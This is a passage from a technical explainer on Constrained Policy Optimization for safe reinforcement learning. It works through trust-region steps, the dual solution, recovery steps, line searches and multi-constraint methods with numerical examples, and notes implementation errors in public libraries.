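H relates a change in parameters to the resulting change in behaviour. For example, suppose a policy has one parameter θ and chooses the first of two actions with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the split is 50:50 and H is 0.25. With a trust-region radius of 0.01, a change x in θ must satisfy ½ · 0.25 · x² ≤ 0.01. This allows x up to 0.28, which moves the split to 57:43.

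H is also the *Fisher information matrix* of the policy, which statisticians use to measure how sensitive a probability distribution is to its parameters. It has a row and a column for every parameter of the network, so the ant's matrix has about 20 million entries. Schulman and colleagues trained game-playing networks with 33,500 parameters, for which H would have over a billion entries.

The formulas for the step require only the vectors H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, which a program can compute without forming H by using *Fisher-vector products*, products Hv for a given vector v. To compute Hv, the program differentiates the average KL divergence with respect to θ, takes the dot product of that gradient with v, and differentiates the result with respect to θ. This computation stores nothing larger than a vector the size of θ.

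*Conjugate gradient* turns such products into a solution of Hx = g. It starts with x = 0, a remainder r = g and a search direction p = g, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute z = Hp and the step length a = rᵀr / pᵀz.
2. Add ap to x and subtract az from r.
3. Set the next direction to the new r plus a multiple of the old p. The multiple is the new rᵀr divided by the old one.

This choice of direction keeps later steps from undoing the progress of earlier ones. With exact arithmetic, the method would reach the solution in at most as many rounds as there are parameters. FSRL stops after ten rounds by default, or sooner if the remainder is tiny. Ten rounds give the combination of g, Hg, H²g and so on up to H⁹g that minimizes ½xᵀHx − gᵀx.

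Some parameter changes hardly affect the actions in the recorded states, so H is close to zero in those directions and its inverse is very large. The step could then go far in a direction about which the batch contains almost no information. *Damping* prevents this by adding a small multiple of v to each product, which replaces H with H + 0.1·I at FSRL's default, where I is the identity matrix. This reduces the inverse from 1,000 to about 10 in a direction where H is 0.001, but barely changes it where H is 10.

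Damping also makes the conjugate gradient calculation converge faster, but it makes the estimated divergence too large, which shortens the steps. In the one-parameter example, the largest permitted step reaches 56:44 instead of 57:43.

FSRL needs up to 22 products per update, eleven for each of the two gradients. An update without a cost constraint would need half as many. Each product takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients, so on the full batch an update takes far more computation than a first-order step, which needs only one gradient. Yang and colleagues cite the amount of computation as a reason to use only first-order steps.

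Schulman and colleagues, however, described conjugate gradient and the subsequent line search as together "only slightly more expensive than computing the gradient itself". The amount of computation depends heavily on how many states are used in each matrix-vector product. OmniSafe (2023), another public library, has a setting that uses only every n-th state. With every tenth state, about twenty products take as much computation as two on the full batch. First-order methods also typically take many gradient steps per batch, which further narrows the difference in computation.

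Schulman and colleagues calculated H from the formula for the KL divergence instead of from the gradients of sampled actions. The formula averages over all possible actions in each recorded state, so H does not depend on which action the agent took there. Training progressed at a similar rate with both methods, and the main benefit of using the formula was that it required less computation and memory.

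### Batch size and radius

The theoretical bounds are too loose to set the radius δ, so designers choose it by experiment. Schulman and colleagues used 0.01 in all their locomotion experiments, and CPO later adopted the same value. Step length grows with the square root of δ, so reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0025 halves the step and cuts the surrogate's error to about a quarter. However, the agent then needs about twice as many updates to cover the same distance, each with a new batch.

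Large batches reduce the noise in all four estimates. The cost gap c needs especially large batches because the noise in its estimate depends on the number of complete runs. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for their simpler robots and 60,000 for a four-legged one. At 1,000 steps per run, a batch contained only 30 or 60 runs. If the cost of a run has a standard deviation of 25, the average over 30 runs has a standard error of 4.6, which is large compared with their limit of 25. With 200 runs, as for the ant, the standard error would be 1.8.

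Large batches also delay corrections. The ant completes about 200 runs under one policy before the next update, even if that policy is unsafe. And a larger batch means fewer updates for a fixed amount of experience. The simpler Safety Gym robots trained for 10 million steps, enough for about 330 updates.

A simulator offers another way to reduce noise. In the "vine" method of Schulman and colleagues, the program returns to a recorded state, tries several actions from it and follows each for a short run. Using the same random numbers in every branch makes the differences between the actions clearer. The method gives much better advantage estimates from the same number of branches, but it takes many more simulated steps and requires resetting the system to arbitrary earlier states, which is impossible with a physical robot.

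### Limits on whole episodes

Ray and colleagues' limit of 25 applies to the undiscounted sum of costs in an episode of 1,000 steps. This limit is easy to interpret because it allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. However, CPO's surrogate predicts discounted cost, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. At γ = 0.99, 25 unsafe steps have a discounted cost of 22 if they occur at the start of an episode, 2.5 if they are spread evenly, and about 0.001 if they occur at the very end.

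Dividing the episode cost gap by the episode length T converts it approximately to a per-step gap. The change in undiscounted cost over an episode equals T times the average undiscounted cost advantage per step, so if b is the gradient of a per-step average, c must also be a per-step gap. For example, with T = 1000, an agent with an average episode cost of 30 and a limit of 25 has an episode gap of 5 and a per-step gap of 0.005. The conversion is approximate when the advantages are discounted, because they give little weight to consequences more than a few hundred steps away.

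The published code of FSRL and OmniSafe does not make this conversion. Both libraries set c to the average episode cost minus the limit but compute b from a per-step average. In the example, the update problem requires a reduction of 5 per step, or 5,000 per episode, from an agent whose total cost is 30. No policy can achieve that, so the program finds the problem infeasible and takes a recovery step. If the agent's total cost is 20, the constraint permits an increase of 5 per step and has no effect on the update.

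The constraint shapes how the step trades reward against cost only in a narrow band around the limit. Within a trust region of radius 0.01, the importance ratios have a standard deviation of at most about √0.02, or 0.14. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average cost advantage can then change by at most 0.14 times its own standard deviation. FSRL rescales the advantages to a standard deviation of 1 by default, so apart from sampling noise the band runs from about 24.86 to 25.14. Below the band, the update increases reward as if there were no limit, and above it, the update only reduces cost. Experiments with this code therefore mostly test a switch between these two kinds of update, and seldom test the step that balances reward against cost.

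## Solving the step through its dual problem

With g, b, c and H estimated, CPO has to find one change x in the policy's parameters. The update problem is to

maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The unknown x has as many components as the network has parameters, but the solution comes from a short calculation with five numbers.

A two-parameter example can show the whole calculation. Let H be the identity matrix, δ = 0.5, g = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6). The trust region is then a disc of radius 1 around the current policy. Reward rises fastest to the right, and cost rises fastest 37 degrees away from that direction, so a step to the right also raises cost. The example uses several values of the cost gap c, from a policy well under the cost limit to one well over it.

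### Linear for cost, quadratic for divergence

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return at the current policy. The same holds for cost, so linearizing either surrogate at that policy also gives a linear approximation of the true return or cost.

CPO keeps the quadratic term in its approximation of the KL divergence because the divergence's first derivatives are zero at the current policy. A linear approximation would be zero for every step x and would therefore allow steps of any length.

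*LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) bounds the error in the linear approximation of cost. If the curvature of the cost return, measured relative to H, is at most L along the step, then every step that satisfies the linear constraint has a true cost of at most d + Lδ. Halving δ therefore halves the possible excess over d. Nobody knows L for a walking robot, so the bound gives the rate at which the error shrinks with δ but not its size.

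The two-decision task shows roughly how large the approximation errors are. Suppose each of its two probabilities depends on one parameter through 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When both rise from 0.1 to about 0.142, the true cost is 2.01 and the surrogate cost is 1.83. The linear approximation in θ predicts only 1.71, which adds an error of 0.12 to the surrogate's 0.18. The quadratic approximation of the divergence is also too low, at 0.0073 in each state instead of 0.0090. A step that exactly meets both approximate constraints can therefore break both original constraints, so CPO checks the step against the batch before accepting it.

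### Prices for the two constraints

The *Lagrangian* attaches a price to each constraint, λ ≥ 0 for the trust region and ν ≥ 0 for the cost limit:

gᵀx − λ(½xᵀHx − δ) − ν(c + bᵀx).

For any step that meets both constraints, the two brackets are zero or negative, so the whole expression is at least gᵀx. Its maximum over all x, permitted or not, is therefore a ceiling on the gain of every permitted step. To find that maximum, set the derivative with respect to x to zero. This gives λHx = g − νb, or

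x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ.

Putting this x back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the prices alone:

D(λ, ν) = (q − 2νr + ν²s)/(2λ) + λδ − νc,

where q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b.

The *dual problem* is to find the multipliers that give the lowest upper bound on the gain. If at least one step strictly satisfies both constraints, this bound equals the largest gain that a permitted step can achieve, a property called strong duality. Substituting the best multipliers into the formula for x then gives the best step.

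In the example, q = 1, r = 0.8, s = 1 and c = −0.5, which means the policy is under its limit by 0.5. The multipliers λ = 1 and ν = 0 give an upper bound of 1, and raising ν to 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.975. The lowest upper bound is 0.92, at λ ≈ 0.693 and ν ≈ 0.454.

A step in the trust region can increase reward by at most √(2δq) and change cost by at most √(2δs). The ratio r/√(qs) is the cosine of the angle between the reward and cost directions, here 0.8. When r is negative, moving in the reward direction lowers cost.

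### From millions of unknowns to two

The vector H⁻¹g is the *natural gradient* of the return, the direction that gains the most reward for a given divergence. H⁻¹b is the natural gradient of the cost. Lim and Yoo prove that the best step is a combination of these two directions. Any step is such a combination plus a remainder at right angles to both, with angles measured by H. The remainder changes neither the predicted reward nor the predicted cost, but it adds to the divergence. Removing it from a permitted step therefore leaves a permitted step with the same predicted reward.

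With m cost limits, the best step is a linear combination of m + 1 directions, the natural gradients of the objective and of each cost. The dual problem has m + 1 unknown multipliers, one for the trust region and one for each limit. The size of the network matters only for computing the natural gradients, which takes one run of conjugate gradient each, and their dot products. After that, the dual problem is the same size for the ant's 4,500-parameter network as for a network with millions of parameters.

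### The closed form for one limit

It is simplest to start by ignoring the cost limit. With ν = 0, the best step is the one TRPO would take,

x = √(2δ/q) · H⁻¹g,

and its gain is √(2δq). If this step satisfies c + bᵀx ≤ 0, it solves the full problem too.

If it does not, the best step lies exactly on the cost boundary, where c + bᵀx = 0. For a fixed λ, D is a parabola in ν with its lowest point at ν = (r + λc)/s. Substituting this value leaves

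(q − r²/s)/(2λ) + λ(2δ − c²/s)/2 − rc/s.

For positive A and B, an expression of the form A/(2λ) + Bλ/2 is smallest at λ = √(A/B). Hence

λ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and ν = (r + λc)/s,

and the gain is √((q − r²/s)(2δ − c²/s)) − rc/s.

Achiam and colleagues reach the same result with a slightly longer method. They find the best λ with the cost limit active and with it inactive, restrict each λ to the range where its formula applies, and keep whichever gives the better dual value.

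For c = −0.5, the formulas give λ = √(0.36/0.75) ≈ 0.693 and ν = 0.8 − 0.346 ≈ 0.454. The step is

x = ((1, 0) − 0.454 · (0.8, 0.6))/0.693 ≈ (0.920, −0.393).

The TRPO step (1, 0) would have raised cost by 0.8 and put the policy 0.3 over its limit. The constrained step points further from the cost direction, so it raises cost by 0.5, the most the limit allows, and still achieves 92% of the reward gain.

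Rearranging the solution separates the step into two parts at right angles:

x = −(c/s) · H⁻¹b + (1/λ) · (H⁻¹g − (r/s) · H⁻¹b).

The term in c is the shortest step to the cost boundary. The other term moves along the boundary in the direction that increases reward the most. In the example, the shortest step is (0.4, 0.3), which has a squared length of 0.25. The squared radius is 1, so the move along the boundary can have a squared length of 0.75, which gives (0.520, −0.693).

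If the policy is instead over its limit by 0.5, only the shortest step changes, to (−0.4, −0.3). The sum is then about (0.120, −0.993). According to the linear approximation, this one update brings the policy back to its limit and still increases the reward by 0.12.

The formulas fail when g and b point in the same direction, since q − r²/s and λ are then both zero. No move along the boundary changes the reward in this case, and Lim and Yoo take the shortest step to the boundary. Training approaches this case whenever it succeeds, because g is a multiple of b at the best policy on the limit. Just before that point, q − r²/s and λ are both small, and dividing by λ lengthens the move along the boundary until the step reaches the edge of the trust region. The update therefore stays the same length while the reward it can gain shrinks, and noise in g increasingly determines the update's direction.

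### When the limit matters

The shortest step to the cost boundary has xᵀHx = c²/s, while the trust region allows at most 2δ. If c²/s is larger than 2δ, the boundary lies entirely outside the region, so every step in the region meets the cost limit if c is negative, and none does if c is positive.

If c²/s is smaller than 2δ, the boundary cuts the region and the update always has a solution. The limit may still have no effect, because the TRPO step can end on the permitted side. In the example, 2δ = 1 and c²/s = c², which gives these results:

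| Cost gap c | c²/s | λ | ν | Step x | Reward gain | Cost gap after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 1.44 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.4 |
| −0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.454 | (0.920, −0.393) | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 1.146 | (0.120, −0.993) | 0.12 | 0 |
| +0.9 | 0.81 | 1.376 | 2.039 | (−0.458, −0.889) | −0.46 | 0 |
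| +1.2 | 1.44 | – | – | none | – | – |

At c = −1.2 no permitted step can reach the boundary, so the cost limit can be dropped from the problem. At c = −0.9 the boundary cuts off part of the disc, but the TRPO step stops just short of it.

A solution can lower the reward. When c exceeds 0.6, every step that meets the cost limit is predicted to do so, and at c = 0.9 the best of these steps has a predicted loss of 0.46. As c approaches 1, both dual variables grow without bound and the step approaches (−0.8, −0.6), the step that lowers cost the most. CPO uses that same direction when the problem has no solution.

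At c = +1.2, the lowest reachable cost gap is 0.2, which is still over the limit. In the dual, this makes the coefficient 2δ − c²/s negative, so D decreases without bound as λ grows. A program that computed λ without first making the test would take the square root of a negative number.

Equivalently, the test compares |c| with √(2δs), the largest change in cost that the trust region allows. The mismatched units in FSRL and OmniSafe make |c| the larger of the two in almost every update, so these libraries rarely reach the middle rows of the table.

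### Two traps in the published formulas

The main text of the CPO paper defines the trust region as ½xᵀHx ≤ δ, as here. The dual of this problem contains the term λδ, but Achiam and colleagues write λδ/2. Their appendix, which gives the closed form, drops the ½ and requires xᵀHx ≤ δ. For that smaller region, λδ/2 is correct, and the formula for λ and the test on c²/s use δ instead of the 2δ used here.

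The appendix formulas give steps that are too short if they are used with the main text's definition of δ. In the example with c = −0.5, the formulas give λ = 1.2, ν = 0.2 and x = (0.7, −0.1). This step meets the cost limit, but it uses only half of the permitted divergence and gains 0.70 instead of 0.92. The error is more serious at c = +0.9, where the problem is wrongly classed as having no solution because the test compares 0.81 with 0.5. Replacing δ with 2δ throughout the appendix formulas corrects both errors.

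OmniSafe's documentation repeats the mismatch between the problem in the main text and its dual. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) rederive the dual from the version with ½ and get the right term, although they swap λ and ν.

The other possible mistake is a sign error. The appendix minimizes gᵀx instead of maximizing it, so its g is the negative of the reward gradient, its r has the opposite sign, and its multiplier is ν = (λc − r)/s. If a program uses the reward gradient in this formula, with r = +0.8 and c = −0.5, the expression is negative for every λ ≥ 0 and the program sets ν to zero. It then takes the TRPO step, which ignores the constraint and ends 0.3 over the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) gives the solver for maximization, with a plus sign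 instead of the minus, but uses the letters r, s and t for what CPO calls q, r and s.

### Several limits at once

With m limits, b becomes a matrix B with one column per cost, while c, r and ν become lists of m numbers, and s becomes an m-by-m matrix S = BᵀH⁻¹B. The dual is then to minimize

(q − 2rᵀν + νᵀSν)/(2λ) + λδ − νᵀc

over λ ≥ 0 and ν ≥ 0. The off-diagonal entries of S record how a step that lowers one cost affects the others.

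Nobody knows in advance which limits will bind. If the binding limits were known, the closed form would still apply, with division by s replaced by multiplication by the inverse of the part of S for those limits. But ten limits can bind in 1,024 possible combinations. Kim, Lee and Oh pass the dual to a general convex solver. Achiam and colleagues never needed a solver because each of their experiments had only one limit.

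Lim and Yoo instead search for the binding limits with an *active-set* method. It begins with the TRPO step. If that step breaks any limits, the method adds the one it breaks by the most to the active set and solves the closed form with the active limits holding exactly. A negative multiplier means a better step exists strictly within that limit, so the method removes the limit from the set. If the new step breaks another limit, the method adds that one. It stops when no multiplier is negative and the step meets every limit.

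We can illustrate this by adding a third parameter and a second cost to the example. Let g = (1, 0, 0), b₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and b₂ = (0, −0.8, 0.6), with gaps of −0.5 and −0.2. The TRPO step breaks only the first limit. Solving with that limit gives the earlier step, (0.920, −0.393, 0), but this raises the second cost by 0.314, more than the 0.2 allowed. With both limits active, the solution is about (0.909, −0.379, −0.172), and the search ends because both multipliers are positive.

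Adding the second limit reduces the reward gain only from 0.92 to 0.91, but it raises the first limit's multiplier from 0.454 to 0.589. Steps that lower the first cost tend to raise the second, so tightening the first limit now sacrifices more reward.

Some successors of CPO use less computation by taking the TRPO step and projecting it onto one limit after another. In the example, this gives (0.76, −0.18, 0), which meets both limits but gains only 0.76. The projections shorten the step and leave about two fifths of the permitted divergence unused. Lim and Yoo show that the result can also depend on the order of the projections when the cost directions overlap.

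The test on c²/s still works for discarding limits. If a policy is so far under one limit that no step in the trust region could reach it, the program can drop that limit whatever the others are. But the problem may have no solution even if every limit passes the test separately. For example, if b₂ is the exact opposite of b₁ and both gaps are +0.5, any step that reduces one cost raises the other by the same amount. To find out whether a solution exists, the program has to find the shortest step that meets all the limits together and compare its divergence with δ.

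Limits that nearly duplicate each other cause numerical trouble. If a designer limits both the time a robot spends beyond 6 metres and the time it spends beyond 6.5 metres, the two cost gradients will be almost parallel. If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.999, inverting S multiplies some errors by 1,000. The sum of the two multipliers is still well determined, but small errors in the batch can greatly change how that sum is divided between them.

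To reduce this problem, LOCU replaces the reward and cost directions with perpendicular ones before solving. It uses a single direction for each group of nearly parallel costs but still enforces every cost's limit. Lim and Yoo tested this on Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk to a goal under six limits, on balance, height, foot timing, speed, contact with hazards and energy use. Clarabel, a general-purpose solver, did worse with the original directions than with the perpendicular ones. Lim and Yoo attribute this to the badly conditioned problem rather than solver failures, because Clarabel flagged only 2 of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate.

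The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two Clarabel versions also followed different rules when no step met every limit. One minimized the total excess over all limits, and the other minimized the excess on broken limits while still enforcing the rest. Cassie began training with some costs about 30 times over their limits, so these rules probably determined many of the updates.

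### The price of the cost limit as a penalty weight

The solution x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ points in the same direction as a TRPO step on the reward minus ν times the cost. CPO is therefore a penalty method that finds its penalty weight, ν, by solving each update problem. The weight is just large enough for the predicted cost to end at the limit, or zero if the limit does not bind.

The weight ν is also the rate at which the update's predicted gain in reward would grow with the limit. At c = −0.5, where ν ≈ 0.454, raising the limit by 0.01 would increase that gain by about 0.0045. Similarly, λ is the rate at which the gain would grow with the radius δ.

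In the table, ν ranges from 0 to about 2, even though g and b, which set the trade-off between reward and cost, are the same in every row. No fixed weight could produce all of these steps, because ν = r/s + λc/s depends on where the policy is relative to its cost limit. The term r/s is the weight for a policy exactly at the limit, and it cancels the rise in cost that pursuing reward would cause. The term λc/s lowers the weight when the policy is below the limit and raises it when the policy is above.

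Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that also took trust-region steps along H⁻¹(g − νb), but carried ν over from the previous update. If this method started the example at c = +0.5 with ν = 0, it would take the full step towards reward and end 1.3 over the limit.

Something similar happened in training. The ants trained with the Lagrangian method stayed close to the limit until about iteration 350, when they learned to run. The weight needed to restrain them then rose faster than the method could increase the weight it applied, and the constraint cost spiked. Starting with a very high weight is not a general remedy. With an initial ν of 1,000, the point robots kept to their limits, but their returns could fall substantially.

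*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) corrects for the multiplier's slow adjustment without solving a dual problem. While the policy is over its limit, CSPO adds a term to the multiplier proportional to the excess divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. This term has the same form as CPO's λc/s, except that CPO measures the length with H⁻¹ and CSPO measures it directly in the parameters. The correction takes effect immediately, while the ordinary multiplier can keep adjusting slowly. CSPO also needs no products with H.

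A weight computed from scratch has no lag, but it depends entirely on one batch, and noise in that batch tends to make the estimated cost gradient too long. If the estimate in the example is (1.6, 1.2) instead of (0.8, 0.6) and the policy is 0.5 over its limit, CPO computes a step of about (0.381, −0.925), which lowers the true cost by only 0.25. A multiplier that changes slowly would average such errors over many batches, whereas CPO can correct them only with the next batch, whose estimate may be wrong in the same way.

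## Restoring feasibility and checking the step

CPO's update problem has no solution when a policy is so far over its cost limit d that no step in the trust region brings the predicted cost down to d. Some runs start this way because training usually begins with random network weights, which don't guarantee a safe policy. The simulated walker Cassie, for example, began far over some of its limits.

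A bad update can also make a feasible policy infeasible. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) named three sources of error in CPO's updates: sampling noise in the batch, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the use of conjugate gradient to approximate products with H⁻¹. The surrogate is a fourth source of error because it ignores newly visited states.

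An apparent violation may be only a measurement error. If the average cost of a batch has a standard error of 4.6, as in the earlier example with 30 runs, a policy with a true cost of 22 appears to exceed a limit of 25 about one time in four. A policy with a true cost of 28 appears to meet the limit just as often.

### The recovery step

The ordinary update can correct a small excess, so CPO switches to a *recovery step* only when the cost gap c exceeds √(2δs), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b as before. This step ignores reward and lowers cost as much as the trust region allows:

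minimize bᵀx subject to ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The predicted cost falls in proportion to the length of the step, so the best step ends on the edge of the trust region. At that point Hx must be a negative multiple of b, which gives x = −aH⁻¹b for some a > 0. Substituting this into ½xᵀHx = δ gives ½a²s = δ, so a = √(2δ/s) and

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b.

The recovery step lowers the predicted cost by √(2δs). In the two-parameter example, with H = I, δ = 0.5 and b = (0.8, 0.6), the step is (−0.8, −0.6) and the predicted reduction is 1. A policy that starts with c = 1.2 therefore still has a predicted excess of 0.2 after this step. If the gradients stay the same, the next update problem has a solution again, and its step of about (0.43, −0.90) removes the remaining excess.

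Achiam and colleagues justified this rule by continuity. As c rises towards √(2δs), the permitted part of the trust region shrinks to a single point, which is the recovery step.

The step always has full length, however small b is. Overestimating the size of the cost gradient does not shorten the step, but noise can still turn it in the wrong direction. Suppose again that the true cost gradient has length 1 and noise stretches the estimate to about 2.2. With H = I, the step achieves about 45% of the possible reduction in cost, and the predicted reduction is five times the real one. If no small change to the policy would lower the cost, b is almost entirely noise, and the formula still gives a full step.

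### What recovery does not promise

Recovery does not protect reward. In the example it lowers the predicted reward by 0.8, and the drop is largest when reward and cost rise in the same direction. CPO's lower bound on return does not apply here, because it assumes the current policy meets the limit.

There is also no bound on the number of recovery steps. If the gradients in the example stayed constant, a policy 5.5 over its limit would need five recovery steps before an ordinary update could bring it within the limit. In practice, the cost gradient changes as the policy changes, and recovery can stall at a policy that is still over the limit.

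*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang et al., 2020) argues that CPO's recovery can be slow. Its algorithm, PCPO, takes the TRPO step and then moves to the nearest policy with a predicted cost of d, even if that policy lies outside the trust region. In the example, the two moves add up to (−0.6, −1.2), which removes the whole predicted excess and loses only 0.6 of reward, but the divergence of 0.9 exceeds the radius of 0.5. Because the step can leave the trust region, PCPO's worst-case bounds for a policy over its limit replace δ with δ + c²/(2s), or 1.22 here. PCPO recovers faster because it relies on the linear approximation farther from the current policy.

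In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) keep the step inside the trust region but require only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction (0.75 on all their tasks), so the step can also take reward into account. In the example, the best step under this rule is about (−0.20, −0.98), which cuts the loss of reward from 0.8 to 0.2. They consider the exact calculation of this step numerically fragile, so their program mixes the TRPO step with the recovery step, which gives about (−0.55, −0.52). The mixture achieves the same cost reduction but loses 0.55 of reward. They designed the method for a cost limit of zero and left its use as a recovery step under positive limits to future work. Agnihotri also includes the reward gradient in a recovery step for one limit, to keep the return close to its current value.

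CPO has no ready recovery rule for problems with several cost limits, since Achiam and colleagues used recovery only with one. A step that lowers one cost can raise another. With b₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and b₂ = (0, −0.8, 0.6) from the earlier example, a recovery step on the first cost raises the second by 0.48. If the second cost was 0.2 under its limit, it ends 0.28 over.

Lim and Yoo's rule lowers the violated costs together without raising the satisfied ones, according to the linear approximation. In this example, such a rule gives the step (−0.91, −0.25, −0.33), which leaves the second cost unchanged and achieves 88% of the possible reduction in the first. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* ranks its limits instead. Its three tiers of update restore feasibility for the average cost before the tail of the cost distribution.

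### The line search

Ordinary and recovery steps both rest on approximations, so CPO tests each step before adopting it. The program applies the proposed change to the network and recalculates the surrogates and the average KL divergence on the recorded batch. If a check fails, it shortens the step and tries again, a procedure called a *backtracking line search*. In OmniSafe, each trial is 80% as long as the previous one, and the search gives up after 20 trials, when the step is down to 1.4% of its original length. It makes three checks:

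- The average KL divergence must be at most δ.
- If the policy is under its limit, the surrogate cost may rise by at most the remaining margin. If the policy is over its limit, the surrogate cost must not rise at all.
- If the policy is under its limit, the surrogate return must not fall. Above the limit this check does not apply, because restoring feasibility may require giving up reward.

The cost check is looser than the one in CPO's published pseudocode, which requires the surrogate cost to meet the limit. Taken literally, the pseudocode would reject the example's recovery step, which leaves the surrogate cost 0.2 over the limit, and shortening the step would only increase that excess. The description in OmniSafe's code contains a different mistake. It gives a policy over its limit an allowance of c, which would let the cost rise further, but the code itself correctly uses zero.

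If every trial fails, the policy stays the same and the agent uses it to collect another batch. Zhang and colleagues criticized CPO for wasting samples this way.

Suppose that the cost limit in the two-decision task is 1.85, and that CPO proposes raising both probabilities as far as the quadratic approximation allows at δ = 0.01. The two trials look like this:

| Trial | Both probabilities | KL divergence in each state | Surrogate cost | True cost | Result |
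|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.151 | 0.0127 | 2.00 | 2.26 | Rejected |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.0078 | 1.77 | 1.92 | Accepted |

The linear approximation had predicted a cost of 1.83 for the first trial, so the search corrects a real error. But the accepted policy still exceeds the limit. The search cannot detect this because it uses the same surrogate and batch as the calculation that produced the step.

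In OmniSafe, the mismatched units also make the allowed increase in surrogate cost far larger than an update would normally cause, so the cost check has no effect for most policies under the limit.

Yang and colleagues tested the search's contribution by running CPO five times with it and five times without it, at δ = 0.01. Without the search, returns varied widely, especially for the point robot on the circle task, but the policies met their cost limits slightly sooner. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the search's shorter, more conservative steps and conjectured that the search would matter little at a smaller radius.

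Shorter steps would slow recovery, because each recovery step lowers cost roughly in proportion to its length. But the experiment removed all the checks at once, so it does not show which one steadied the returns. It also did not test the conjecture about the radius. In the two-decision task at δ = 0.0001, the full step's divergence would still be about 2.5% too large, and the search would shorten the step by a fifth unless damping had already done so. Omitting the search would do little harm there, though, because the errors in predicted cost would be much smaller.

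### Alternating at the limit

Near the cost limit, a run can alternate between steps chosen to increase reward and steps that undo the resulting cost. This happens when √(2δs), the largest predicted cost reduction from one update, is small compared with the errors in c. A small radius, a noisy cost estimate, or the mismatched units in the public libraries can cause it.

The two-parameter example shows roughly how much reward this loses. Suppose the gradients never change, and a program takes the TRPO step whenever the policy is under its limit and the recovery step whenever it is over. Each TRPO step gains 1 in reward and adds 0.8 to the cost. Each recovery step loses 0.8 in reward and lowers the cost by 1. To keep the cost level on average, five updates in nine must be TRPO steps, so the average reward gain is 0.2 per update. CPO's constrained step at the limit gains 0.6 without raising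 the predicted cost. The alternating program also starts four updates in nine from a policy over the limit.

OmniSafe logs a case number for every update, which makes the pattern easy to find:

| Case | Current policy | Can one update reach the cost boundary? | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Under the limit, with almost no cost gradient | Not tested | TRPO step |
| 3 | Under the limit | No | TRPO step |
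| 2 | Under the limit | Yes | Solution of the dual problem |
| 1 | At or over the limit | Yes | Solution of the dual problem |
| 0 | Over the limit | No | Recovery step |

A run that balances reward against cost has many updates in cases 1 and 2. An alternating run jumps between cases 3 and 0 and repeatedly logs the alert "Attempting infeasible recovery!" A separate entry records which trial of the line search succeeded, or 0 if none did. The log also includes the multipliers, but in case 0 the program stores the scale factor √(2δ/s) as ν, so a plot of ν over an alternating run mixes multipliers with step sizes.

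With a cost limit of zero, CPO can stop alternating and stagnate. Costs are never negative, so no policy can be below the limit. Kanwar and colleagues argue that recovery drives CPO to a cautious policy that cannot earn more reward without a temporary rise in cost, which the constraint forbids. On a task where a simulated car drives in a circle, CPO completed 99% of episodes without a violation but earned a reward of only 0.96. Their own method was equally safe and earned 7.5.

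They also measured the angle between CPO's updates and the reward gradient. It was mostly around or above 90 degrees, so they inferred that CPO spent much of its time in recovery. The angle alone does not establish this, because an ordinary update can also lower reward, as it does in the two-parameter example when the policy is 0.9 over its limit. The case numbers would show directly how often CPO was in recovery.

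Other algorithms switch in similar ways. CRPO alternates between reward and cost updates by design. C-TRPO reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies, but still takes steps that only reduce cost once a policy exceeds the cost limit.

### Replacing recovery with a penalty

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one rule for feasible and infeasible policies. Their method, FCPO, searches the trust region for the policy that maximizes

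surrogate return − σ · max(0, surrogate cost − d).

With several limits, the penalty is σ times the sum of the excesses. Every policy in the trust region is now a candidate, so the problem has a solution no matter how unsafe the current policy is.

The penalty is *exact*, meaning a finite σ can reproduce the solution of the constrained problem. Any σ at least as large as the multiplier ν is enough. The fixed penalties that Achiam and colleagues tried on the ant lack this property because they also penalize cost below the limit.

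In the two-parameter example, FCPO with σ = 5 would take the same step as CPO until c reached 0.99. Beyond that point ν exceeds 5, and it grows without bound as c approaches 1, so no fixed σ matches CPO's step for every policy. At c = 1.2, where CPO would use recovery, the result depends on σ:

| Rule | Step | Change in reward | Excess after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCPO, σ = 0.5 | (0.89, −0.45) | +0.89 | 1.65 |
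| FCPO, σ = 1 | (0.32, −0.95) | +0.32 | 0.88 |
| FCPO, σ = 5 | (−0.71, −0.71) | −0.71 | 0.21 |
| CPO's recovery step | (−0.80, −0.60) | −0.80 | 0.20 |

FCPO with σ = 5 lowers the cost almost as much as recovery does and loses slightly less reward, but with σ = 0.5 it makes an unsafe policy worse.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with a large enough σ, an idealized version of FCPO never increases the total violation. Once the policy meets its limits, it stays feasible and its return never falls. This version includes worst-case error terms like those in CPO's fully guaranteed update and, like that update, takes very small steps. Replacing those terms with a trust region weakens the guarantee, because the true cost can then exceed the limit by as much as CPO's worst-case error plus any excess that the update leaves.

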